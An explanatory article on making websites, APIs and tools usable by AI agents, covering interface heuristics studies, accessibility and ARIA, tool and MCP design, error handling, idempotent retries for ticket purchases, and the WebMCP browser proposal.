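Liu and colleagues add four heuristics for these problems: (A) make visual states easy for agents to perceive, (B) keep layouts stable and controls consistent, (C) show clearly at each step how to go forward, go back and recover, and (D) offer documentation in a form agents can use, including explicit procedures for common jobs.

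To test the additions, they built UI-Verse, a set of word processors that share the same 63 functions but have different interfaces. The baseline versions followed Nielsen's ten heuristics, and the revised ones also followed some or all of the new four. For A, one revision replaced labels that appeared only on hover with permanent text. For B, another let the agent rotate a picture with buttons, where the baseline required dragging. Each agent had at most 30 steps per task. These are the success rates before and after:

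| Agent | A | B | C | D | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.13 → 0.31 | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.03 → 0.38 | 0.13 → 0.59 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 0.12 → 0.32 | 0.13 → 0.23 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 0.08 → 0.23 | 0.12 → 0.54 |
| Agent-S3 | 0.26 → 0.49 | 0.18 → 0.45 | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.18 → 0.41 | 0.21 → 0.61 |

The revised interface did better in every comparison, and the four heuristics worked better together than any one did alone. Together, they also cut the average time per task by between a third and a half. Single heuristics didn't always save time, and OpenCUA-7B became slower with B alone and with C alone.

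Liu and colleagues also had a language model classify the cause of each failure, and human annotators largely agreed with the overall pattern of its classifications. With heuristic A, the share of Agent-S3's attempts that failed at grounding dropped from 42% to 12%, while the share that failed through poor reasoning rose from 25% to 37%. Presumably Agent-S3 now hit the right button in some tasks where it had missed it before, but went wrong later.

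These gains look larger than a typical site owner should expect. The researchers wrote tasks that depended on the parts of the interface they had changed, so 0.59 is the success rate on those tasks, not on word processing in general. Heuristic D also gives the agent written procedures, much like Gao's instruction file, and it produced the largest single gain for Qwen3-VL-8B, so part of the combined improvement comes from better instructions rather than a better screen. Qwen3-VL-8B and OpenCUA-7B are small open models, and Agent-S3 used GPT-5.4-Mini for planning.

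The two projects also disagree on how many paths a task should have. Liu and colleagues want a single explicit path, because alternatives create ambiguity. Gao recommends two, one guided and one direct, and lists this principle as measured. A railway that offers both a step-by-step booking form and a "repeat my last journey" button would be following Gao's advice but not Liu's. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same site.

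Four human volunteers, all researchers with backgrounds in computer science and AI, also compared the old and new interfaces. They looked at six screenshots of each version for every task and judged appearance, fluency, layout and overall usability. Most of their judgments were ties, but in some cases they slightly preferred the versions that followed heuristic A. However, they didn't carry out the tasks themselves, and fluency is hard to judge from screenshots. Larger buttons and permanent labels also take up room, which may matter more on a customer's phone than in a desktop word processor.

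### Is accessibility work the same as agent work?

Mike Barton, an executive at the accessibility company AudioEye, writes on SitePoint that agents need developers to do the same work that accessibility specialists have long asked for. Kulikowski and More say that everything they suggest for agents also improves a site for people. If they are right, the railway can fix its accessibility faults and does not need a separate programme for agents.

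When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser, *Publishers and Developers*, its page of answers for site owners, advised them to add descriptive ARIA roles, labels and states to buttons, menus and forms so that ChatGPT could understand them. In *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, the accessibility specialist Adrian Roselli predicted that this would make the web worse. He argued that search marketers, who had stuffed keywords into image descriptions for decades, would now do the same with ARIA, and he had already seen it happen in `aria-label`. If a ticket seller labels every button "cheap refundable train tickets", a blind customer's screen reader will announce those words instead of the ones on the screen.

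The advice also leaves out the W3C's first rule of ARIA, which is to use a native HTML element wherever one already has the needed meaning and behaviour (quoted in Search Engine Journal's *The Accessibility Tree Is How AI Agents Read Your Site*, 2026). A `div` with `role="button"` appears in the accessibility tree as a button, but it doesn't respond to the keyboard unless a developer adds that behaviour. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, according to its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, so the advice concerns a browser that no longer receives updates.

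Affora's results partly support Roselli, since adding ARIA and structured data to the existing pages had no measurable effect. Accessibility was still relevant, because correcting semantics raised success from 43% to 67%. Keeping choices and state visible, which accessibility standards don't generally require, raised it further to 90%. A closed panel with a proper name and a correct `aria-expanded` attribute is accessible, but an agent may never open it. React Aria, which Adobe designed around accessibility, came seventh of the nine implementations.

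Barton cites a different study as evidence, but it doesn't support his claim. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 sixty everyday tasks on a Windows computer. It completed 78.3% of them with a mouse, a keyboard and a normal view of the screen, 41.7% with only a keyboard, and 28.3% with the screen magnified to 150%. But the researchers restricted the agent and left the software as it was, so these figures don't measure the effect of making a page more or less accessible. The keyboard-only agent also wasn't much like a screen-reader user, because it still received full screenshots and couldn't use what the screen reader announced. The eight blind and low-vision participants completed about 85% of the same tasks without a mouse, so most of the software did work with a keyboard, which the agent was just bad at using.

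Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues describe failures that are more useful to a designer than the percentages. Even with a mouse, the agent often failed when the control it needed was in a submenu or behind an overlay. Under all three conditions, it sometimes completed every step except the last, such as pressing "Save". The blind and low-vision participants looked for an explicit confirmation before they considered a task finished.

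Accessibility faults are certainly common enough to affect agents. The accessibility organisation WebAIM scans the home pages of the top million websites each year with an automated tool. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports that the average number of errors per page rose from 51 in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026. The share of pages with at least one detectable failure rose from 94.8% to 95.9%, though Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, points out that a statistician would probably call that normal variation. The table shows the share of home pages with each of the six commonest faults, with the 2025 figures from WebAIM (2025) and those for 2026 from Search Engine Journal:

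| Fault | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Missing image descriptions | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Missing form labels | 48.2% | 51.0% |
| Empty links | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Empty buttons | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| Missing document language | 15.8% | 13.5% |

The table gives only weak support to Search Engine Journal's conclusion that the web is becoming harder for machines to read. The largest rise was in low-contrast text, which made up more than half of all errors in 2025 but does not affect an agent that reads the accessibility tree. Faults that do hide a control's purpose, such as empty buttons and missing form labels, rose by one to three percentage points. The average home page also grew by 22.5% to 1,437 elements, so any agent that receives the page's code has more to process.

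The same data don't prove that ARIA causes errors, although people have used them to argue against it. In 2026, pages with ARIA averaged 59.1 errors and pages without it averaged 42. A year earlier, the averages were 57 and 27, and WebAIM warned that ARIA hadn't necessarily caused the difference, because pages that use it are also more complex. The newer figures strengthen that warning, because the average rose much more on pages without ARIA.

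WebAIM suspects that AI-assisted coding is one reason why pages are growing more complex. Coding agents can also repair accessibility faults, with mixed results so far. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) cites one study in which ChatGPT fixed 37 of 39 faults on two sites, and another, covering 88 sites, in which only about 70% of faults were fixable. Some of the models' supposed fixes changed a page's meaning. A railway that uses a coding agent for repairs should therefore compare the accessibility tree before and after, and check that the button for the €74 fare still has the right name and buys that fare.

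## APIs and tools for a model that calls them

Even if the railway builds its booking page well, an agent still has to read the page, find the right control and press it. An API or a tool removes most of that work. In 2025 Song and colleagues used WebArena to compare an agent that only browsed, an agent that only called APIs and their hybrid agent, which could do both. The API agent completed more tasks than the browsing agent, and the hybrid's success rate was more than five percentage points higher than the API agent's.

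More tools don't always make an agent more efficient. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) compared three kinds of web agent on WebArena and found that giving them tools generally increased token use. The increase was largest for a hybrid agent, which spent extra steps finding and choosing tools from a huge API library.

### One call from start to finish

The railway's developer starts by writing a definition. In the format that Anthropic's *Define tools* documents, it could look like this:

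```json
{
  "name": "railway_search_fares",
  "description": "Finds fares for one adult on one date. Use it before buying a ticket. Returns each fare's ID, price and refund terms, cheapest first. It does not reserve or buy anything.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "from_station": {"type": "string"},
      "to_station": {"type": "string"},
      "travel_date": {"type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD"},
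      "refundable_only": {"type": "boolean"},
      "max_price_eur": {"type": "number"}
    },
    "required": ["from_station", "to_station", "travel_date"]
  }
}
```

The harness sends this definition to the model provider together with the user's instruction. Anthropic's API then copies it into the system prompt, the text that precedes the conversation, so the model receives the tool as something to read. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, write a tool as

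$$t_i = \langle name_i,\; desc_i,\; schema_i,\; impl_i \rangle$$

The last item, $impl_i$, is the program that carries out the call. It stays on the railway's server, so the model has to choose a tool using only the other three items. If the description includes a seat reservation that the program never makes, the model cannot discover this before it calls the tool.

To search for the ticket, the model writes a structured request:

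```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "railway_search_fares",
  "input": {
    "from_station": "Ghent",
    "to_station": "Cologne",
    "travel_date": "2027-05-14",
    "refundable_only": true,
    "max_price_eur": 80
  }
}
```

So far the model has only produced text. The harness reads the request and sends it to the railway's program, which runs the search. The harness then adds the result to the model's context under the same `id`, for example as "flex-0914: Flexible, €74, refundable for a €5 fee". In the notation of the agent loop, the call is the action $a_t$ and the result is the next observation, $o_{t+1}$.

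Wang and colleagues distinguish two errors in choosing a tool. A model may call no tool when a suitable one exists, or it may call the wrong one. It can also choose the right tool but give it the wrong arguments. A schema lets software reject a number where a date should be, but it won't catch a valid date in the wrong month.

Developers could once get around the first failure by forcing the model to use a particular tool. Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return an error if a developer tries this, so whether they call the railway's tool depends on their instructions and the railway's definition of it.

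### MCP

Without a common standard, the railway might have to write a separate connector for every agent product. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 to solve this problem, as *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) recounts. The railway runs an MCP server, and each harness contains an MCP client. The client asks the server for its list of tools and gives their definitions to the model. When the model writes a call, the client forwards it in this form, with some metadata that the example leaves out:

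```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "railway_search_fares",
            "arguments": {"from_station": "Ghent",
                          "to_station": "Cologne",
                          "travel_date": "2027-05-14"}}}
```

(WebMCP lets an open web page offer tools in a similar way.)

Since a July 2026 change to MCP, every request carries its own protocol version and client details, and the protocol no longer keeps a session open between requests, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Any of a railway's machines can therefore answer any request. If the railway wants to remember a half-finished booking, one of its tools has to return an identifier, such as `basket_51`, which the model passes back as an argument in the next call.

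The protocol standardises the exchange but does not specify how much text it should contain. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains that existing implementations put full schemas and full results into the context window, which leaves less room for the user's instruction and the model's reasoning. Ordinary programming faults can also stop agents from using tools. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies 19 issues in which a server failed to make its tools available in a usable form, 16 of them because developers had declared the tools incorrectly. Such a fault could prevent agents from finding the railway's search function even if the function itself works.

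Connecting a model to MCP tools can make its answers worse. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) tested six models on three categories of task and found that accuracy fell by an average of 9.5% when the models used MCP tools automatically. Those models are now well over a year old, and the tasks tested whether retrieved information improved an answer. The result may not apply to tasks such as buying a ticket, which a model can't do without an outside function.

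### How many tools, and how much each should do

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* treats turning every API endpoint into a tool as a common error, although it is the quickest way to build an MCP server. An endpoint is an address that accepts one kind of request. The railway might have `list_stations`, `list_trains`, `list_fares` and `get_fare_conditions`, and an agent would have to call all of them in the right order and pass identifiers between them. It could also skip the last call and buy a fare without checking the refund terms.

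Anthropic recommends building a few tools that each handle a whole task. Its example is a `schedule_event` tool that finds a free time and books it, instead of separate tools for listing users, listing events and creating an event. Lù and colleagues give a smaller example from browser software, a `goto` action that combines selecting the address bar, typing an address and pressing Enter. The railway's `railway_search_fares` tool likewise returns prices and refund terms together.

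A tool can also do too much. A `buy_cheapest_ticket` function would need only one call, but it would buy the €59 fare, which the user cannot cancel. Anthropic's *Define tools* suggests combining related operations, such as creating, reviewing and merging a code change, into one tool with an `action` parameter. This saves space because the operations share a definition, but a railway has good reason to keep searching and buying separate, because only buying spends the customer's money.

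Large collections of tools use many tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes an agent with five MCP servers and 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked for anything. At the price used earlier for web pages, $2 per million tokens, sending these definitions at each of 20 steps costs $2.20, about as much as reading a page's full HTML each time. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that PayPal's tool schemas together came to 140,200 tokens, or 70% of a 200,000-token context window. Providers can charge less for text they have already processed, but the definitions still take up space in the window.

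They also slow the agent down. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that, in tests with Qwen3-MAX, a single call took more than 100 seconds with 120 tools loaded and more than 200 seconds with 180. The model also made more mistakes as schemas filled more of the context, and the share of cases in which it called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites several other studies in which accuracy fell as catalogues grew or as developers added tools with similar meanings.

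One remedy is to load tool definitions only when the agent needs them. Anthropic's version gives the model a search tool of about 500 tokens, and each search loads perhaps three to five full definitions. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, this raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The newer model gained much less, so part of the accuracy problem may disappear as models improve, but the method would still save tokens. Anthropic sees little benefit for an agent with fewer than ten tools.

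The railway may have only three tools, but a customer's agent could also have access to hundreds from other companies. Tool search matches names and descriptions, so it would probably never find a tool named `query_db_2` with the description "Executes query".

The model can also write a program that calls many functions and returns only the final answer. To find the cheapest refundable fare in May, for example, a program can run 31 searches and return one line, whereas separate calls would put 31 lists of results into the model's context. Anthropic reports that this approach cut average token use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297, with small gains in accuracy on two other tests. It would add a step for no benefit if the task needed only one search and one purchase.

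Very large services have gone further by giving agents a few general tools. Pinecone, a company that sells databases for AI applications, describes how Cloudflare reduced an API with 2,500 endpoints to two functions, one for searching the API and one for running code against it. Defining every endpoint in full would have taken more than a million tokens, while the two functions take about a thousand. Microsoft 365 replaced its separate tools for each procedure with a handful that each combine a verb with a path, according to Nordic APIs' *How We Redesigned the Microsoft 365 API Surface for Agents*.

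A short list of tools can leave gaps, however. Pinecone warns about agents that start a task with a company's tools and discover halfway through that there is no tool for the next step. If the railway offers tools for searching and buying but none for refunds, it should state this in the description and give the address of the page where customers can cancel.

### Names, parameters and descriptions

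In the example, the user asked for a ticket under €80, but it is unclear whether `max_price_eur` includes fares equal to the limit. Adding "inclusive" to the parameter's description would remove the doubt, and the model could then write 79.99 to exclude a fare of exactly €80.

Anthropic recommends unambiguous names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`. It also suggests starting each tool's name with the name of its service, because a customer's agent may have search tools from a railway, an airline and a hotel at once. The most common failures it has seen are agents choosing the wrong tool or the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. In its tests, whether the service's name came at the start or the end of a tool's name also affected results, but the better position varied by model.

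A schema can define `travel_date` as text without showing which format the railway requires. Developers can add sample inputs to the tool definition, which raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's internal tests. A simple example adds 20 to 50 tokens. Better descriptions can also correct unwanted behavior. When Anthropic launched its web search tool, Claude kept adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results until the developers improved the tool's description.

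Many published tools fall short of this advice. Wang and colleagues collected 10,831 MCP servers and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare the descriptions with the code. These are some of the defects they counted:

| Defect | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated tool name | 7,894 |
| Confusing description of the function | 3,572 |
| Wrong meaning given for a parameter | 3,449 |
| No description of the returned value | 3,093 |
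| No indication of when to use the tool | 2,972 |
| Irrelevant detail | 2,904 |
| Missing side effects | 773 |

A side effect left out of a tool's description is rarer than the other problems but could cost a traveller the most. For example, a tool described as "Confirms the selected fare" might also charge the customer's card.

The researchers then tested whether description quality changes which tool a model picks. They took ten kinds of server, wrote descriptions that were good or poor in one respect, and ran 100 queries on each server, ranging from vague to fully specified. Clearly describing what a tool does and when to use it raised its selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accurate descriptions added 8.8 percentage points, and complete ones added 5.9. When several servers offered the same function, the one whose description met the researchers' standard was selected 72% of the time, against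 a baseline of 20%.

These effects are large, but the experiment measured only which tool the model selected, not whether it went on to complete a task, and it used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. It also replaced every tool's name with a random identifier so that only the descriptions could matter. It therefore can't show how much harm repeated names do, even though they were by far the most common defect. Many of those names are generic, like `read_file`, and cause confusion only when an agent has two tools with the same name loaded at once. The 72% figure also gives companies a commercial reason to write descriptions that attract models, which a dishonest company could exploit.

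There is less agreement on how long a description should be. *Define tools* asks for at least three or four sentences per tool and calls detailed descriptions the most important factor in performance, but developers quoted in *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* complained that overlong descriptions stopped their MCP tools from working. Both can be right, because a four-sentence description is short, but five hundred of them add up to a lot of text for the model to read. Loading tools on demand makes longer descriptions more practical.

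### Results and errors

SWE-agent, a coding agent built at Princeton University in 2024, gave early evidence that the form of a tool's output matters. Its "agent-computer interface" was a small set of commands for searching, viewing and editing files. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18% of 300 software bugs with these commands and 11% with an ordinary command line. The rate fell from 18% to 12.7% when the viewing command showed whole files instead of 100 lines at a time, and to 15% when the editing command no longer rejected edits with syntax errors. Current models fix far more of these bugs, but tool designers still show files in parts and check edits for syntax errors.

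The railway's search should therefore return a short list of fares and make clear that the list is incomplete. Suppose it returns the day's 20 cheapest fares, none of them refundable. An agent that doesn't know about the limit may report that the railway sells no refundable tickets. A last line such as "Showing 20 of 340 fares; set refundable_only to true to narrow the search" prevents this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limits tool results to 25,000 tokens by default.

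Shortening each entry also helps. In an example from Anthropic, a detailed result from the messaging service Slack takes 206 tokens and a concise one takes 72. But the concise version leaves out the identifiers that an agent needs to fetch the replies in a conversation. Anthropic suggests a parameter that lets the agent choose between the two. For the railway, even the short version must include the fare's identifier, because the agent needs it to buy the fare.

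Anthropic's two guides differ on what an identifier should look like. *Writing effective tools for agents* advises against UUIDs, which are long random strings of letters and digits, and reports that replacing them with meaningful names reduced invented answers. *Define tools* recommends returning stable identifiers, including UUIDs. A result such as "flex-0914: Flexible, €74" satisfies both guides because it pairs a short code with a readable label.

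If the agent sends `"travel_date": "14/05"` and the railway replies only "Invalid request", the agent has to guess which argument was wrong. Pinecone wants every error to name the faulty field, give the fix, and link to the documentation if the fix doesn't fit in a sentence. The railway would then reply, "travel_date must be in the form YYYY-MM-DD, for example 2027-05-14." Pinecone also gives each error a fixed code, so ordinary programs can rely on the code when the company improves the wording. It distinguishes a missing password or key from a rejected one because they need different fixes.

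Pinecone tested this on its own product in three runs of Claude Sonnet 5, giving the agent a key but no documentation. All three runs succeeded. The agent that sent requests directly to the API made its first successful call on its third turn. The other two used Pinecone's Python library and spent nearly half their turns working out how to call its functions from bare error messages. One of them eventually read the library's source code. Three runs are very few, as Pinecone acknowledges, but the results are consistent with Gao's finding that agents recover better when error messages include the remedy.

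### A timeout and two tickets

Some errors come with no message. The agent calls `railway_buy_ticket` for the €74 fare, and the harness reports a timeout after 30 seconds. *RetryBench* (2026) distinguishes three cases. The purchase may have failed before it began, may still be in progress, or may have gone through without showing up yet. Calling the tool again is right in the first case but buys a second ticket in the other two, and the agent can't tell from the timeout which case it is in.

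An idempotency key solves the problem if the railway supports it. The key is a unique code for one intended purchase, and every attempt at that purchase carries the same code:

| Step | Railway ignores keys | Railway checks keys |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends the purchase | Charges €74, issues ticket A | Records the key, charges €74, issues ticket A |
| The reply gets lost | Agent gets a timeout | Agent gets a timeout |
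| Agent sends it again | Charges €74, issues ticket B | Finds the key, returns ticket A |
| Result | Two tickets, €148 | One ticket, €74 |

If the user notices the second ticket, cancelling it costs the €5 fee. With the fixed fare, the whole €59 would be lost.

The railway's server should record the key before it takes payment. If it records the key only afterward, it won't recognize a retry that arrives during the payment and will start a second purchase. When a retry arrives while the first attempt is still running, the server should reply that the purchase is in progress. It should also refuse a known key that arrives with a different fare or date, since each key identifies a single purchase.

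Somebody has to create the key, and it is easy to get this wrong. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the call itself:

$$k = \mathrm{hash}(agent\_id,\; action\_type,\; payload,\; timestamp\_bucket)$$

The hash function always turns the same inputs into the same code. The payload is the content of the request, and the last input is the time period in which the request falls. If each period lasts five minutes, a first attempt at 10:04:50 and a retry at 10:05:10 get different keys, and the agent buys two tickets. If the user wants two identical tickets and the agent orders them separately within the same period, both orders get the same key, so the second looks like a retry and the user gets only one ticket. It is safer for the harness to create a random key when the agent first decides to buy, store it, and reuse it for every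 attempt at that purchase.

Without a key, the agent can check the customer's bookings before retrying. This helps, but *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* notes that it leaves a short interval in which duplicates can still occur. The list of bookings may also be out of date. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tests agents with a tool for posting on four social networks. New posts on Weibo can take up to three minutes to appear in the list of recent posts, so an agent that checks after ten seconds may find nothing and post again. The tool accepts an idempotency key for all four networks, but only Mastodon acts on it. The tool's description mentions both the delay and the limited support for keys, but an agent that received only the schema could not learn about either.

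The study gives some agents extra rules for these situations. They should treat a timeout as an unknown outcome, check before repeating anything that creates, sends or charges, allow for documented delays, and reuse the same key. If they can't confirm that an irreversible action failed, they should ask a person or report the result as uncertain. An agent that never retried would avoid duplicates, but it could leave the traveller without a ticket. *RetryBench* therefore counts both unsafe retries and purchases that an agent abandoned when a safe retry was available.

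### Does good API design already cover this?

Kin Lane, who has written about APIs for many years, makes this objection in *Agents. It Is All APIs. Nothing Has Changed* (2026), which treats agents as the latest use for APIs, after websites, phones and chatbots. A later post on Lane's site, API Evangelist (2026), compares an agent to a newly hired engineer, since both have to guess at inconsistent field names and stumble over undocumented required parameters.

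In a Microsoft test, the style of an API did not affect whether coding agents succeeded, which supports Lane on this point. Mastykarz (2026) tested three styles with six models over 1,356 runs. A REST API gives each thing, such as a ticket, its own address and uses different HTTP verbs to read, create or delete it. A POST-only API uses a single verb for everything, and an RPC-style API names the function to run, such as `buyTicket`. A railway with a working API in any of these styles therefore has no reason to rebuild it in another for agents.

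*Designing APIs for Agents* (2026) argues that good design for agents differs from good design for people. Its author now prefers extremely long names and distrusts most software packages built for human programmers. This is an opinion based on experience, with no measurements to support it. It conflicts with Anthropic's observation that the tools that work best for agents are also easy for people to understand.

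Pinecone accepts most of Lane's argument, and adds that human programmers used to make up for badly designed APIs with their own time. It considers only a few requirements new, including a deliberately chosen set of tools and a token budget.

Programmers and agents seem to differ in when they do the work. A programmer who connects a travel site to the railway reads the few relevant pages of documentation, writes the retry code once and tests it before any customer uses it. An agent may receive the definitions of several hundred unrelated tools along with the railway's, and it decides whether to retry while a real payment is pending. Lane is right that an engineer would have trouble with the same undocumented parameter, but the engineer can ask a colleague before buying anything.

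## Tools declared by the page, and whether agents need their own interface

A customer who opens the railway's page is often already logged in, with a discount card on file and a half-completed search. The railway's MCP server has none of this unless its developers recreate the login and customer data there. WebMCP is a proposed browser feature that puts the tools in the page instead. The page declares which functions an agent may call, and they run in the customer's open tab. Despite its name, WebMCP covers only the declaration of tools and doesn't use MCP's protocol.

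### From declaration to ticket

The railway's developer could declare the fare search like this:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "search_fares",
  title: "Search fares",
  description: "Finds fares for one adult on one date. Returns each fare's ID, price and refund terms. Does not buy anything.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      from_station: { type: "string" },
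      to_station: { type: "string" },
      travel_date: { type: "string", format: "date" },
      refundable_only: { type: "boolean" }
    },
    required: ["from_station", "to_station", "travel_date"]
  },
  async execute(input) {
    const fares = await findFares(input);  // also used by the search button
    showFares(fares);                      // updates the visible list
    return { content: [{ type: "text", text: JSON.stringify(fares) }] };
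  }
});
```

According to Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP and AI agents*, the browser then collects the page's tools and gives them to the agent, along with the page's address and title. The agent calls one as it would any other tool. The browser runs the tool's `execute` function inside the page, with the customer's own login, and returns the list of fares to the agent.

*WebMCP*, the specification from the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group, requires the browser to refuse a tool with an empty description, a name longer than 128 characters, or a name that another tool on the page already has. A developer can attach a signal that withdraws a tool, so the railway could offer `buy_ticket` only after the customer or the agent has selected a fare. By default, content that the page embeds from other sites, such as an advertisement, can't register tools.

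When the agent calls `buy_ticket`, the page could open a dialog reading "Flexible, €74" and wait for the customer to approve it. Chrome for Developers (2026) says developers can request such a confirmation for sensitive actions, so the railway decides whether to ask for one. An earlier version of the specification names a function for this, `requestUserInteraction`, but marks its steps "TODO". Cloudflare runs browsers for agents on its own servers, and in one of its examples a tool named `complete_booking` waits until a person selects "Confirm". That person must first open a live view of the remote browser, so an agent that works while its user is asleep may lose the fare.

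### Annotating an ordinary form

The railway can also turn its existing search form into a tool by adding two attributes:

```html
<form toolname="search_fares"
      tooldescription="Finds fares for one adult on one date."
      action="/fares">
  <label for="from">From</label>
  <input id="from" name="from_station" required>
  <label for="to">To</label>
  <input id="to" name="to_station" required>
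  <label for="date">Date</label>
  <input id="date" name="travel_date" type="date" required>
  <button type="submit">Search</button>
</form>
```

*Declarative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026) explains that the browser builds the schema from the form. Each field's `name` becomes a parameter, the `required` attributes carry over, and the options of a drop-down list become the permitted values. A field's description comes from its label unless the developer writes a separate one for agents.

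When the agent calls this tool, the browser moves to the form and fills it in where the customer can see it. Chrome draws a dashed outline around the form. The customer must then press "Search", unless the developer added `toolautosubmit`, which lets the browser submit the form by itself. Automatic submission would be reasonable for a search but risky for a payment. The page's code can check whether an agent triggered the submission and can send the results back to the agent instead of loading a new page.

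Web developers call this version declarative and the JavaScript version imperative, and so far they have mostly chosen the imperative one. Dominic Farolino of Google reported in August 2026 that pages in Chrome's trial had registered imperative tools about 172 million times and declarative ones about 20,000 times. The declarative figure is uncertain, because minutes from a meeting three days earlier mention "a couple million" declarative registrations. The totals are also a poor measure of how many sites take part, because a page probably registers its tools again each time it loads.

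Farolino explains that many tasks don't fit a form. Submitting a form normally loads a new page, but a tool may need to filter a list in place or add a layer to a picture in an editor.

### Who supports WebMCP

WebMCP is a draft from a W3C community group, with editors from Microsoft and Google. It is not a W3C standard or on the W3C standards track. Chrome is running an origin trial of WebMCP, in which a site signs up to use the experimental feature with its real visitors. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) planned the trial for versions 149 to 156 and estimated that the feature would ship in version 157.

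Microsoft's position has been harder to read. In September, Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, complained that Microsoft had co-written the specification and then "buried it behind a flag" in its Edge browser. By 5 November Edge had an origin trial too, according to the unofficial guide *WebMCP*. The table combines the guide's list with the position of Safari's developers, who announced their opposition in June:

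| Product | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Trial, from version 149 |
| Edge | Trial, from version 150 |
| ChatGPT desktop app | Supported |
| Brave | Experimental |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display glasses | Planned, off by default |
| Firefox | Position under discussion |
| Safari | Opposed |

*WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products by late August. OpenAI calls the tools "site tools" and offers them in the browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app. According to Search Engine Journal, they then required GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra and were unavailable to enterprise and education accounts. Shopify is adding tools to many of the online shops it hosts, including tools to search the catalogue, choose a product variant and look up the shop's policies. Google has been slower with its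 own assistant. At its developer conference in May, it said support in Gemini in Chrome was coming soon but gave no date, according to PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last*.

Nabors lists the changes that have forced early adopters to rewrite their code. In March the group removed two functions for setting and clearing all of a page's tools at once. Some weeks later it replaced the function for removing a single tool with the withdrawal signal, then moved the interface from `navigator.modelContext` to `document.modelContext`.

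The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which examines how new features would affect the web as a whole, has not finished its review of WebMCP. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public record of that review, shows members divided from the first discussion in June. On 26 October they published their concerns and postponed their verdict until they could consider an updated position from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and discussions at the W3C's annual meeting. Farolino says that Mozilla supports the imperative version in principle and has asked for changes. On 1 December, Valkhof's *WebMCP is an exciting feature built for the wrong target* (2026) still described WebMCP as unfinished and without the support of every browser.

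### The case for a separate interface

The idea of building an interface for agents is older than the current draft. In 2025 Lù and colleagues proposed an "Agentic Web Interface", which a site would provide alongside the pages that people use. They deliberately left out a prototype and offered six principles instead:

- Standardised: sites share a structure and a set of actions.
- Human-centric: the interface preserves the user's control and privacy, so a person can pause the agent and change its task.
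- Safe: access controls and other safeguards protect users and websites from malicious agents, malicious content and serious errors.
- Optimal representations: the agent receives what it needs for the task and nothing else, and can ask for particular types of content.
- Efficient to host: agents don't add to the site's computing load.
- Developer-friendly: the interface works with the site's existing systems.

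A site could let agents do more than its API allows but less than a person can. For instance, the railway might let an agent search, sort and buy, but not change the account password. Lù and colleagues also suggest queues for agents' tasks, so that heavy agent traffic doesn't slow the site down for people.

WebMCP only partly follows this proposal. It gives the agent short results instead of a whole page and lets developers reuse existing code. But Lù and colleagues want the same action to have the same result everywhere, and WebMCP standardises only how a site declares a tool. One railway may offer `search_fares` and another `find_trains`, with different inputs. WebMCP also does little to reduce hosting costs, because the browser has to load the full page before the agent can see any tools. In September Marcos Cáceres, a TAG member, noted that the layer for managing permissions was still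 missing.

### The case for one interface

WebKit, the team behind Safari's engine, thinks a second interface is the wrong way to help agents. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, quotes its statement that if agents struggle with a site's actions, "that is a gap in the page's own semantics". WebKit wants to close such gaps in HTML and ARIA so that people and assistive technology benefit too. It regards an agent as a kind of assistive technology and thinks it should operate a site as its user would. It particularly objects that the WebMCP proposal describes its tools as "not designed for ingestion by accessibility technology".

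WebKit also doubts that tools are as reliable as their supporters believe. The agent still has to choose a tool by its description, and according to the specification itself, there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior" (quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*).

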